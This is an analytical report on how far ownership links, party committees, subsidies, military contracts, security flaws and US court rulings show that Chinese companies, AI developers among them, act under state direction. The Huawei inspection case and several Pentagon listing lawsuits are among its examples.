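Many private companies in China have state shareholders, and the law gives those shareholders unusual power. A state investor can nominate a director with a stake of any size, while an ordinary investor needs 3% of the company's shares, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector*, part of a 2021 report to Congress. Courts have also voided contracts to transfer state assets because the state's asset agency had not approved them.

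The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues used China's company registration records to measure ownership links between the state and private owners. CSIS, a Washington think tank, summarizes their results in *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*. They counted a private owner as directly connected if it held at least 10% of a joint venture with a state owner, and as indirectly connected if it had no such venture but shared one with a connected private owner. Of the 1,000 largest private owners, ranked by the registered capital of the companies they owned, 78% were connected to the state, including 63% directly. The number of directly connected owners almost tripled between 2000 and 2019.

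A private owner's direct connection to the state can involve only a small part of its business. In 2019 the family behind the East Hope Group, a private conglomerate, held at least 10% of 236 companies. Only 26 of these were joint ventures, and 14 of those were with state owners. The family counts as directly connected because of those 14 companies, about 6% of the total.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that 15.3% of all nonstate companies had a state shareholder in 2019, up from 9.9% in 2000, and that the largest were far more likely to have one. Because a state shareholder is partly a sign of size, analysts judging a leading AI company should compare it with other leading companies, where state shareholders are common.

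Companies often seek a state partner for business reasons. In the late 1990s the carmaker Chery could get a license to build cars only by selling a 20% stake to a state-owned rival, and it later bought the stake back. The state can also become a shareholder without wanting to direct the company. During the 2015 stock market crash, state funds bought shares to prop up prices and then kept many of them. According to Rithmire's Good Authority article, more than 2,500 listed companies have minority state shareholders, which is probably over half the companies on China's two main exchanges.

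In research described by CSIS, Franklin Allen and colleagues found that companies in which the central state held a 10% to 30% stake grew 73% faster than purely private ones. Companies with majority state ownership did worse on every measure. The faster growth may come from the state's help, or the state may have picked companies already doing well. Either way, a founder could see good commercial reasons to accept a state investor.

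In 2019 Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran an experiment with Chinese firms that were looking for investors. On average the firms disliked investors with government ties, especially ties to the central government. They did not significantly mind ties to local governments below the provincial level, perhaps because they expected local officials to care more about business than politics. The firms would hardly object to central government money if it came without interference, so they seem to think the state has real power over the companies it invests in. Their reluctance also suggests that many companies with state investors are not eager to serve the state.

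### Golden shares

A golden share is a small stake, often 1%, with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over important decisions. In April 2021, a state-backed internet fund paid about $309,000 for 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in China, and an official from the internet regulator joined the subsidiary's board. At that price, the state was clearly buying access rather than seeking a financial return. A similar stake in an affiliate of the social media company Weibo gave its holder the right to appoint one of three directors.

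In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) looked at 15 companies that China's science ministry had named "AI National Champions". At the end of 2024, the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17%, and ten of them, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state shareholder at all. But these figures cover only the parent or main operating company, and a golden share can be held in a subsidiary instead. Tencent's state ownership is listed as zero even though a state fund has bought a small stake in one of its subsidiaries.

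State investors can also influence a company without a golden share. The state-owned operator China Mobile held about 12% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek by 2021. It nominates a director to the committee that advises iFlytek's board on long-term strategy, major investments and research priorities, but it agreed not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. Cheng and Lim argue that such directors make companies more responsive to policy. This is plausible, but they studied how the state can exert influence rather than which decisions it changed.

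Nobody has published a reliable count of golden shares. They are probably much rarer than party committees, so a golden share should distinguish a company more than a party committee does. However, the policy began in 2013 with state-owned media, and ByteDance and Weibo both run platforms that carry news, video or public comment. A golden share in such a company is good evidence that officials want a say in what Chinese users see, but weaker evidence that they direct what the company does abroad.

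### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution requires any organization with three or more party members to form a party unit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the share of nonstate companies with a party committee rose from 0.9% in 1998 to 16% in 2008, 58% in 2013 and 73% in 2017. The 2017 figure comes from the Party, whose officials had reason to report progress, and some committees may do little.

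A party committee can take part in appointments and management decisions, organize political education and report on employees. In Anhui province, the Party sent about 10,000 instructors to private companies in 2013 to help build party organizations. Managers worried about interference, so the Party presented the committees as good for business and had them urge party members to work harder. By 2016, about 70% of foreign companies in China also had committees. Samsung and Nokia confirmed that they had party units in their Chinese operations, but few people would infer from this that Beijing directs either company.

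Charter amendments that give the party committee a larger role are more informative, because few nonstate companies adopt them. Between 2015 and 2018, only about 6% did, compared with nearly 90% of state-owned enterprises. No one required nonstate companies to make the change, so those that did may have been trying to please officials. The amendments therefore fit the political-favor explanation at least as well as state direction.

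### The National Intelligence Law and other duties

The Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* lists the 2017 National Intelligence Law among several security laws that compel companies to give the state information or support if it asks. Chinese law also requires companies to accept government supervision and to "bear social responsibilities", which can include helping with national development goals. These duties leave a company with little legal ground for refusing an official request.

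These duties apply to companies that make rice cookers as well as those that make hacking tools, so they can't show which company is acting on orders. Officials also have to know what a company has before they can ask for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which generally emphasizes the state's reach, acknowledges that the state's power to direct companies "often exceeds its awareness" of what they are doing. Before the 2015 crash, for example, regulators poorly understood the online lenders that were helping people buy shares with borrowed money. In the commission's view, the Party is adding committees and state investments partly to close this gap. Their spread is therefore a sign of weak past oversight as well as growing power.

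### Subsidies and state investment funds

Officials can use subsidies to influence companies without giving them orders. Cheng and Lim argue that local governments rely on money to steer AI companies because commands have limited effect on private firms in a fast-moving industry. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for AI model research and training. Guizhou offered cheap electricity and land for data centers, and Shandong funded suppliers of humanoid robots. Local officials' careers depend partly on growth and on their support for national priorities, so they compete to attract the same companies.

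The state also invests through guidance funds. A government agency usually puts in 20% to 30% of a fund's target and tries to raise the rest from others. China had 1,741 of these funds in early 2020, with a combined target of about $1.6 trillion, but they had raised less than half of it. Some couldn't find suitable companies and left the money in the bank. Many had local aims. Zhejiang province required its funds to invest 80% of their capital locally, and the city of Fuzhou required all investments to stay within its province. Money from such a fund links a company to local officials who want jobs and tax revenue, so the investment is weak evidence of a plan in Beijing.

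Researchers have counted subsidy programs and budgets more often than the companies that benefit, so it is hard to say how much more common subsidies are among state-directed companies than among ordinary ones. Knowing the terms of a subsidy is more useful than knowing that a company received one. Norris found that finance gave the state influence over mining and oil companies because they paid for their large deals mostly with debt, and the state controlled much of the banking system. A company that would fail without state money has a much stronger reason to obey than one that could easily repay a grant.

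### Executives' political posts

A study by the law scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, cited by Cheng and Lim, found that the founder or controller of 95 of China's top 100 private companies had formal ties to the party-state. Among AI companies, Tencent's Pony Ma has sat in the national legislature and Baidu's Robin Li in the country's top political advisory body. These posts bring founders into regular contact with officials and give them a position they could lose.

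Founders also use the posts to lobby. In 2022 Li called for policies to speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Ma has submitted more than 50 proposals on the digital economy and related subjects. One study that Cheng and Lim cite found that Chinese companies also spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed, apparently to win over the new leaders. All of this fits the political-favor explanation well.

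The head of a state-owned company such as CNPC might hope for a senior government job, which only the Party could give. Ma is a founder whose main interest is Tencent, so losing a seat in the legislature would be a much smaller loss for him.

### How much a common link can prove

Many ordinary companies have these links, which limits how much any one link can raise the odds of state direction. Even if every state-directed company had a given link, the link's likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the share of ordinary companies that have it. The table applies this limit to a company with a 10% prior chance of state direction and assumes that nearly all the companies or owners in each group are ordinary.

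| Link | Group measured | Share with the link | Highest possible ratio | 10% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the intelligence law | All companies in China | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Founder or controller with party-state ties | Top 100 private companies | 95% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| Direct or indirect ownership connection | 1,000 largest private owners | 78% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Party committee | Nonstate companies, 2017 | 73% | 1.4 | 13% |
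| State shareholder | Nonstate companies, 2019 | 15.3% | 6.5 | 42% |
| Larger party role in the charter | Nonstate companies, 2015–2018 | About 6% | 17 | 65% |

These limits are generous, because some directed companies will lack the link. The 42% for a state shareholder would also be much lower if the comparison included only large companies. The 65% for a charter change rests on the assumption that every directed company has made one, which is unlikely. Analysts also cannot multiply the rows together, because a founder's seat in the legislature, a party committee and a state co-investor may all result from being a large Chinese company.

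### Potential control and actual direction

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concludes from these links that "any entity may be compelled to act" for the Chinese government, whoever owns it. The links are everywhere, which supports this claim about potential control. A government choosing equipment for its phone network needs to know what the supplier could be forced to do in ten years, and a clean record so far offers only limited reassurance.

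China's leaders could make the powerful oil companies comply when they concentrated on one problem, but they couldn't concentrate on everything. This suggests that the state can probably use almost any company, but not all of them at once. Potential control is therefore most worrying in a war or a major crisis, when leaders would agree on what they wanted and give it their full attention. It is a poorer guide to ordinary business decisions that no senior official has time to consider.

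The Atlantic Council describes the same means of control but warns that the Party's command over companies is "not ironclad". It notes that some projects under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, were existing commercial ventures with a new label. It also advises policymakers to doubt that companies will readily damage their own business. These cautions concern actual direction, meaning whether the state caused a particular act. Links that nearly every large company has can't show this, however much power they give the state.

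Both readings can be right because they answer different questions, but even careful accounts can conflate those questions. The Atlantic Council presents the telecom company ZTE's sales to sanctioned countries as a case of Beijing directing a company, but ZTE could also have made those sales for profit.

Its account of Australia is more convincing. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, Chinese agencies directed companies to restrict imports of Australian goods, including coal and cotton. Researchers could point to the instruction, the dispute that explained it, and the trade the companies had chosen to do before it.

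Even proof that the state or party directed a company's decision may reveal little about national strategy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recounts a Reuters report about a large American consumer goods company whose party committee pressed it to put a new facility in a particular area. The committee changed the company's decision, but the area's local government only wanted to attract investment.

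## Military sales, unprofitable behavior and technical flaws as evidence

Analysts use ownership, party committees and legal duties to judge what officials could make a company do, and the company's conduct to judge what it is actually doing. Selling to the army, losing money in ways that suit the state and shipping products with security holes all look more incriminating than having a party committee. But companies often do these things for ordinary reasons, which limits what each can prove about the state.

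### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The best public evidence on military sales comes from contract notices. In the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analyzed 2,857 AI-related contract notices that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They searched procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "unmanned". They classified each candidate twice, once with a longer list of keywords and once with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. They counted anything that might involve AI, including data processing and hardware that could run AI systems, so some of the contracts may be mundane.

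The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where possible, and studied the 338 suppliers that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value, where known | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
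| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nearly three quarters of the suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned enterprises won much larger ones. Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties.

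A company that reports no state ownership may still have some. iFlytek Digital, the only such company to win 20 contracts, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, the speech-recognition company part-owned by China Mobile. After that, its ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. Another such supplier, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, had received large investments from two regional governments. The 243 companies are mostly newcomers to the defense industry, but the study can't show how many are free of state money.

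The dataset also leaves out secret contracts. The values in the public notices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The most sensitive work probably goes to suppliers the army has long trusted, so newcomers may have a smaller share of the secret contracts than of the public ones.

### What a contract can prove about a supplier

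A contract is strong evidence that the army wants a technology and that the supplier is willing to provide it. Contracts can also reveal suppliers that other methods miss. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their defense ties, had classed East China Normal University as low risk, but the university won five of the contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 14 were rated medium or low risk and eight had no rating.

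Contracts are much weaker evidence of state direction, because companies have good commercial reasons to want them. At least 3,789 organizations bid, and more than half of them won nothing. McFaul and colleagues note that military work can bring higher profit margins than civilian work, which is more competitive. A public contract can also lead to invitation-only contracts, and registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.

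Military-civil fusion may have encouraged some of these companies, but the study could not establish how many. It found that 73 of the companies reporting no state ownership started between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting the policy. China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly then, so an entrepreneur could have started a drone company for either reason.

The dataset also does not show what share of ordinary technology companies sell to the army, because the researchers started with military suppliers. The likelihood ratio depends on that share. Suppose half of all state-directed AI companies have a military contract. If 5% of ordinary AI companies have one too, a contract multiplies the odds of state direction by 10, but if 40% do, it multiplies them by only 1.25. Researchers could estimate the share by searching the notices for a random sample of Chinese AI companies.

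The type of product also matters. One of iFlytek Digital's contracts was for a speech-processing and translation system, which civilian customers might also want. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, which the force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The military's purpose in buying the drone is fairly clear, and Tengden must have known what kind of customer it was serving. But it may still have built the drone for the money, as arms makers in other countries do.

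### When the army uses a model its developer did not sell

An army can also use a company's technology without buying anything from the company. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices on a PLA procurement platform, over six months, for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that releases its weights. That is few for a platform with about 25,000 new notices a day, but it shows that parts of the army wanted these models in particular.

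Private contractors won most of the work. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei's chips. Cheung and Lau don't say that DeepSeek won these contracts, and the contractors could have downloaded the weights without DeepSeek's involvement. What an analyst can infer about DeepSeek depends heavily on how the army got the model.

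| How the army got the model | What the developer did | What this is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| It bought the model from the developer | Bid for the work and took the army's money | Willingness to serve the army |
| A contractor paid the developer to adapt it | Helped build the tool | The same, if the developer knew who the customer was |
| A contractor downloaded the weights | Released them to everyone | Almost nothing about the developer's attitude to the army |

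The tenders alone don't support Cheung and Lau's broader statement that DeepSeek is moving "deeper into the orbit of the Party-state". Few people would conclude that Meta was working for Beijing if a PLA contractor built a tool on Llama. Evidence that DeepSeek's staff had adapted a model for the army would support the statement much better.

Military researchers have also complained about DeepSeek's models. Experts at an army academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms, and V3 sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets. Others worried that open-source components could leak data or let an enemy tamper with the system. One would expect these problems if the army was adapting a general-purpose product. But weapons built to order have faults too, so the problems are only weak evidence that DeepSeek did not design the models for the army.

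For a government worried about Chinese military power, the developer's motives may matter less than the result, since the army gets the capability either way. But to decide whether to punish DeepSeek, or to learn what Beijing has asked the company to do, the government needs to know how the army got the model.

### Testing whether money follows profit or politics

Companies and banks reveal something about their motives by where they put their money, especially when they could have earned more elsewhere. A single bad investment could be a mistake, so economists study hundreds or thousands of decisions and test which facts predict them. A simple version of the test looks like this:

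*money received* = *a* × political value + *b* × commercial value + *c* × need + other factors

For Chinese finance abroad, a researcher might measure a country's political value by how often it votes with China at the United Nations, its commercial value by its trade with China, and its need by its poverty. The researcher can then estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. If *a* is large and *b* is close to zero, money goes to political friends even when they are poor business prospects. If the sizes are reversed, money goes to the countries with the best business prospects.

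In *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to Chinese official finance in Africa from 2000 to 2013. They separated aid, which includes grants and cheap development loans, from finance on terms closer to the market's. Foreign policy was the main influence on which countries got aid, while economic interests better explained who got the rest. Critics who treated all of this money as "aid" had therefore combined two kinds of finance that China gave for different reasons.

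The result makes sense, because a lender that gives money away or charges very little interest must want something other than interest payments. But the test works less well when political and commercial value go together. A country that sells China a lot of oil may also vote with it, and if nearly all the countries in the data did both, nobody could separate the two motives. Causation can also run the other way, since a government may start voting with China because it has received Chinese money.

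*Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked $2.2 trillion in Chinese state loans and grants from 2000 to 2023. The share that counted as aid fell from 22% to 1% over the period, so an analyst today can rarely identify a political loan by its generous terms and has to look at what the money buys.

In 2015 China adopted Made in China 2025, a plan to become largely self-sufficient in ten high-technology industries. Parks and colleagues found that the share of state lending for foreign acquisitions that went to sensitive sectors, such as robotics and quantum computing, rose afterward from 46% to 88%. In 2016, for example, the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China lent $150 million to help a Chinese company buy a robotics equipment company in Michigan (Euronews, 2025).

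This is good evidence that state banks followed the plan, because the change was large and matched a policy the government had announced. It is weaker evidence about the borrowing companies. Many may have already wanted foreign technology and found that banks had become more willing to finance it, which would be state support. The share could also have risen partly because the banks cut their lending for other kinds of acquisition. The same researchers also concluded that many Chinese loans in the United States, which has received more than $200 billion, were made for profit.

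They also found that Chinese lenders often sent money for sensitive purchases through offshore shell companies, which made the purchases harder for regulators to notice. But the use of shell companies is poor evidence of a secret plan if ordinary investors use them too. In *China's Global Ownership*, Bai, Ke and colleagues (2025) traced 6,409 foreign companies to Chinese owners with stakes of at least 10%, and about 65% of the ownership chains ran through a tax haven.

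### What happens after a Chinese owner arrives

Bai and colleagues also studied how companies changed after Chinese investors bought into them. Their data cover 161,773 very large companies in 159 countries from 2012 to 2021. They compared each company's results before and after it gained a Chinese owner with the results of companies without one. They ran the same test for American, Japanese and Indian owners.

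| Owner's country | Research spending | Patents | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rose 6.8% | Little or no gain | Fell 1.1 percentage points |
| Japan | Rose, but by less | No clear gain | Fell somewhat |
| United States | Little effect | Little effect | No consistent fall |
| India | No consistent rise | No consistent rise | No significant effect |

Profitability here is annual profit as a share of assets. It averaged 3.9% among companies without Chinese owners, so a fall of 1.1 points is large. State-owned buyers accounted for most of the fall and much of the rise in research spending. Private Chinese buyers behaved more like other multinationals. The companies they bought were more likely to become suppliers to Chinese firms, while those bought by state-owned enterprises were not.

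The researchers conclude that China uses foreign ownership to build technological capacity and accepts lower profits in the short run. The difference between state-owned and private buyers supports this, but the researchers also describe the extra spending as inefficient, which is a different explanation. Spending would be higher and profit lower whether the state knowingly gave up profit for technology or managers overpaid for companies and then ran them badly. State-owned enterprises with easy credit can survive more such mistakes than most companies. Japan's results are another reason for caution, since a milder version of the pattern appeared there without state-owned buyers driving it.

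The buyer may also earn back the money at home. After Chinese state-owned enterprises made their first foreign acquisition in a developed country, their average count of granted patents rose from about 94 to 265. For those whose first purchase was in a developing country, it rose from 94 to 96. These simple before-and-after averages don't show that the acquisitions caused the increase, because fast-growing companies may both buy foreign rivals and file more patents. But if the technology does flow back to the parent, a private owner might also accept losses at the foreign company as part of a profitable investment.

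To test whether state policy caused these changes, the study compared industries that Made in China 2025 had targeted with similar ones it had not. After 2015, the probability of Chinese ownership rose by 0.3 percentage points more in the targeted industries than in the others, mainly because of state-owned buyers. Average profitability fell by 0.39 points more. The rise in ownership is useful evidence that the plan influenced acquisitions, but the new owners can't have caused most of the fall in profitability. If three more companies in every thousand gained a Chinese owner, each would have had to lose about 130 points of profitability to lower the overall average by 0.39. The study also did not find that Chinese ownership had much effect on rival companies' profits, so something else probably caused most of the fall.

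### From an average to a single company

Even a sound average is weak evidence about any one company. An average fall of 1.1 points could mean that every acquired company lost 1.1 points, or that one in ten lost 11 points and the rest lost nothing. In the second case, most of the buyers would have behaved like ordinary investors.

The groups of companies being averaged are also mixed. Bai and colleagues count the mining company Rio Tinto as controlled by a Chinese state-owned enterprise because of Chinalco's stake, which grew from the 9% purchase in 2008 that Norris described to about 14%. That is a reasonable way to sort thousands of companies, but a 14% shareholder usually can't run a company against the wishes of the other shareholders, so the classification doesn't show that Beijing ran Rio Tinto.

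Averages are more useful as base rates. If profits usually fall after a state-owned enterprise buys a foreign company, another fall is weak evidence of a special order from Beijing. A private Chinese buyer that kept funding a failing foreign laboratory, with no benefit to its own products, would be more unusual. An analyst would want to know who was paying for the losses and whether officials had asked the company to continue.

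### Huawei and the British inspectors

Outsiders can look for technical flaws by examining the product itself. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, has had more of this scrutiny than any other company, but the first major American inquiry into it relied mostly on questioning people. In 2012, House Intelligence Committee investigators interviewed officials at the headquarters of Huawei and its rival ZTE. Committee members met senior executives in Hong Kong, and both companies testified at an open hearing in September.

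The committee's report came out that October and described the two companies as a major security threat. It urged regulators to block their mergers and acquisitions in the United States and advised the government to keep their equipment out of its systems, according to *US panel*, an Associated Press article (Pennington, 2012). Investigators can use interviews to judge whether executives give convincing answers about their ties to the state, but not to find out what is in the software.

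Britain already had Huawei equipment in its networks and chose to inspect it. Huawei paid for an evaluation center in Banbury, where staff examined the company's products for weaknesses. The center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the government set up a board to oversee its work. The arrangement gave Britain unusually detailed knowledge of a foreign supplier's products.

In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence". The law firm Skadden (2019) called the report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any government. According to CRN's *British Watchdog Finds 'Serious' Huawei Security Vulnerabilities*, the center had told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, some from earlier product versions. Fortune (2019) noted that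 an attacker who exploited the flaws could stop a network from working.

The report also addressed intent. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, did "not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei quoted that sentence in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019).

News outlets reported the findings in opposite ways. In the South China Morning Post, Li and Soo wrote that the board had "ruled out" state interference as the cause, which is stronger than saying the board did not believe interference was the cause. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* focused on the board's statement that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and warned in its headline that Huawei's software could be backdoored (given a hidden way in) without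 notice. The warning was about what someone might be able to do with the equipment, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it as evidence that Beijing planned to do it.

The problems remained a year later. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* summarized the 2020 findings. The inspectors had become more capable, and an audit by Ernst & Young found no major concern about their independence from Huawei's headquarters. But Huawei's approach to software development was still increasing the risk to British operators, and the board could still offer only limited assurance.

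In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had restricted the company's access to chips, and officials doubted that they could vouch for equipment built with substitutes. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2020) noted that the board had no input into the government's decisions. Britain had decided that it could no longer manage the risk, whatever Beijing intended, so the ban did not overturn the finding about state interference.

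### Why a flaw rarely reveals a motive

Security flaws are common in complicated software, and badly run engineering teams produce many of them. A supplier under secret orders would probably have serious flaws in its products, but so would a careless supplier with no orders. Finding a serious flaw therefore barely changes the odds that the supplier is under secret orders. Hundreds of flaws are even harder to interpret. If someone had planted one of 300, an inspector who picked a flaw at random would have a 1 in 300 chance of choosing it.

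Anyone planting a flaw would also want it to look like an accident. A company could lose its foreign customers if someone found an obvious backdoor, whereas a small error in checking the length of a message would look like thousands of honest errors. Careless engineering would make such a flaw easier to hide, so Huawei's poor workmanship doesn't prove its innocence, though it isn't evidence of guilt either.

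Some findings would be much more revealing, such as a secret key that only the manufacturer could use, or extra code in equipment sold to one country's government but not to other customers. Another would be that Chinese intelligence had used a flaw before anyone outside the company could have known about it. Carelessness rarely explains such findings. By contrast, a hole that any skilled hacker can use is a risky tool for a state, because its enemies can use it too.

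A state can still exploit an accidental flaw. If Huawei's engineers found a serious error in their own product, Chinese intelligence could ask them to report it and delay the repair. The delay would then be strategic even though the original mistake was not. Analysts looking for intent might therefore learn more from how a company handles its flaws than from the flaws themselves. They could check whether it repairs equipment for Chinese and foreign customers at the same speed, and whether it is slower to fix the flaws most useful to spies.

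The British judgment about state interference deserves more weight than an outsider's reading of the same flaws, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of an intelligence agency and could draw on secret information. But the judgment covered only the defects inspectors had found, not any they had missed or anything Beijing might ask for later.

### What a clean inspection leaves open

A clean inspection would have been only modestly reassuring. If a product has a 10% chance of containing a planted flaw, and inspectors would find such a flaw 30% of the time, a clean inspection lowers the chance to about 7%. A clean result from better inspectors would lower it further, but they would also need to confirm that the network runs the same software they examined.

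Even accurate inspections of a company's software cannot rule out a later order from the state. Network equipment needs regular updates from its supplier, so a company that had delivered clean software for years could be told during a crisis to add a backdoor or withhold an urgent repair. Inspectors can check each update before operators install it, but holding up an urgent repair for inspection leaves the network exposed.

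## How US courts have tested claims that companies serve China's military

Governments usually keep their reasons for distrusting a company secret, though Britain published what its inspectors found in Huawei's products. American lawsuits also make some of these reasons public. When a company sues to get off the US Defense Department's public list of "Chinese military companies", the department has to give the court its reasons, and the company's lawyers can check the unclassified parts against the department's sources. Xiaomi, DJI, Hesai and WuXi AppTec have all sued, and their cases show how officials used ordinary facts about a company to reach a conclusion about its military role.

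### The Section 1260H list

Congress first required such a list in 1998, when Section 1237 of a defense law directed the Defense Department to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The department published nothing until June 2020, when it named 20 companies. That November, President Trump barred Americans from investing in companies on the list.

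Congress created the present list in 2021, in Section 1260H of a later defense law. To qualify, a company must do business in the United States, directly or indirectly, and fit one of two categories. The first covers companies that are owned or controlled by the Chinese military, police or security services, are affiliated with them, or act for them. It also covers companies with the same ties to three civilian agencies: the industry ministry, the commission that manages central state-owned companies, and the agency that oversees defense science.

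The second category is the "military-civil fusion contributor". A company can fall into it by knowingly accepting state help connected to military planning, operating in a military-civil fusion zone, or holding a license for military production. The June 2026 list had 188 entries, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026).

A listing bars a company from Defense Department contracts and from some funding by other departments. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that from 2027 contractors also won't be able to supply the department with certain products that include listed companies' goods or services. A listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

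Another rule penalizes contractors for using lobbyists who also represent a listed company. Alibaba dropped dozens of lobbyists after the department put it on the list in June 2026, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). In October a judge ruled that the government could not refuse contracts to companies just because they shared lobbyists with Alibaba. The ruling did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

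### Xiaomi's award and investment plan

The department put Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on the older Section 1237 list in January 2021 without giving a reason. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced a two-page memo containing two facts from the company's annual report. China's industry ministry had named the chief executive, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and Xiaomi planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, technologies the department considered essential to modern warfare.

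In *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the two facts were not enough, even together. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the head of an infant formula company. A local district had nominated Lei, and officials from several ministries had chosen him, so the award was weak evidence of a tie to the industry ministry in particular.

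Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI were just as ordinary. Its main competitors were also selling phones with these features, and a company that refused to develop them would soon have been unable to compete. Contreras worried that the department's reasoning would cover any Chinese company working on dual-use technology, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The government's lawyer also conceded that the government could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state.

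The case depended partly on the meaning of "affiliated". The government argued that it could mean having a common purpose or being closely associated. Contreras chose a narrower meaning, under which one company must effectively control the other or both must have the same owner or controller. Xiaomi met neither test, and he blocked the restrictions while the case continued. Xiaomi's market value had fallen by roughly $10 billion within about a month of the listing.

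### DJI's technology center

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, has been on the Section 1260H list since 2022. By the time its case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, the department's explanation was longer than Xiaomi's memo, but officials had blacked out much of it. The public part concerned DJI's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, which a Chinese planning agency had granted it. The D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) sets out the department's reasoning, which had four steps:

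1. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, belongs to China's military planning apparatus because it does economic planning for a defense mobilization body.
2. The agency recognized DJI as one of 1,636 technology centers.
3. A Chinese news article said that these centers enjoy tax breaks, money from state funds and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan.
4. DJI was therefore knowingly receiving help through the military planning apparatus.

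DJI challenged the third step, arguing that the article showed only that DJI could get these benefits, not that it had received any. The judges accepted the department's inference. The article said that centers enjoy the benefits, and it described DJI's long history of seeking and receiving other subsidies. A company would also likely use a lower tax rate on imported equipment if it could. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received anything through the program, but the judges did not count a lawyer's statement as evidence.

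The inference about money is reasonable, since few companies turn down a tax break. The first step is more doubtful, because it treats ordinary industrial support as military assistance. The commission plans China's whole economy, so many companies deal with it for reasons unrelated to defense. But DJI did not dispute the department's description of the commission, so the court had no reason to test it.

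DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status and made products with military uses, yet were not on the list. The judges rejected this too, because the facts about those companies were not in the record and the department had never decided, after considering the companies, to leave them off. The department did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

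That is a sensible legal rule, because otherwise the department could hardly list anyone. But DJI's comparison is a good objection to using the status as evidence of military ties. If foreign carmakers have the status, it can't distinguish companies that serve the Chinese military from large manufacturers with research departments, so its likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

DJI did win on one point, the finding that it "contributes" to China's defense industry. Both sides agreed that the department had to make this finding as well as find that DJI received help. The department had blacked out all of that section of its report except the heading, but the lower court had upheld the finding using other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. According to the law firm White & Case, that court had noted that DJI's technology has clear military applications.

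The appeals judges held that a court cannot supply a reason the agency did not give, since the hidden reason might be unrelated to the facts the lawyers were now stressing. They sent the question back to the lower court, which can read the classified version, and DJI stayed on the list.

### Hesai's right to answer

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distance and help cars detect their surroundings. The department listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October, the department removed Hesai from the list, then relisted it with additional reasons. Hesai's lawyer recalled in Todd's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that his team was elated by the removal and then crushed when the new listing followed hours later.

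On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the department had violated Hesai's constitutional right to due process. Before making a listing final, the department must notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It can postpone these steps only if it shows a specific need.

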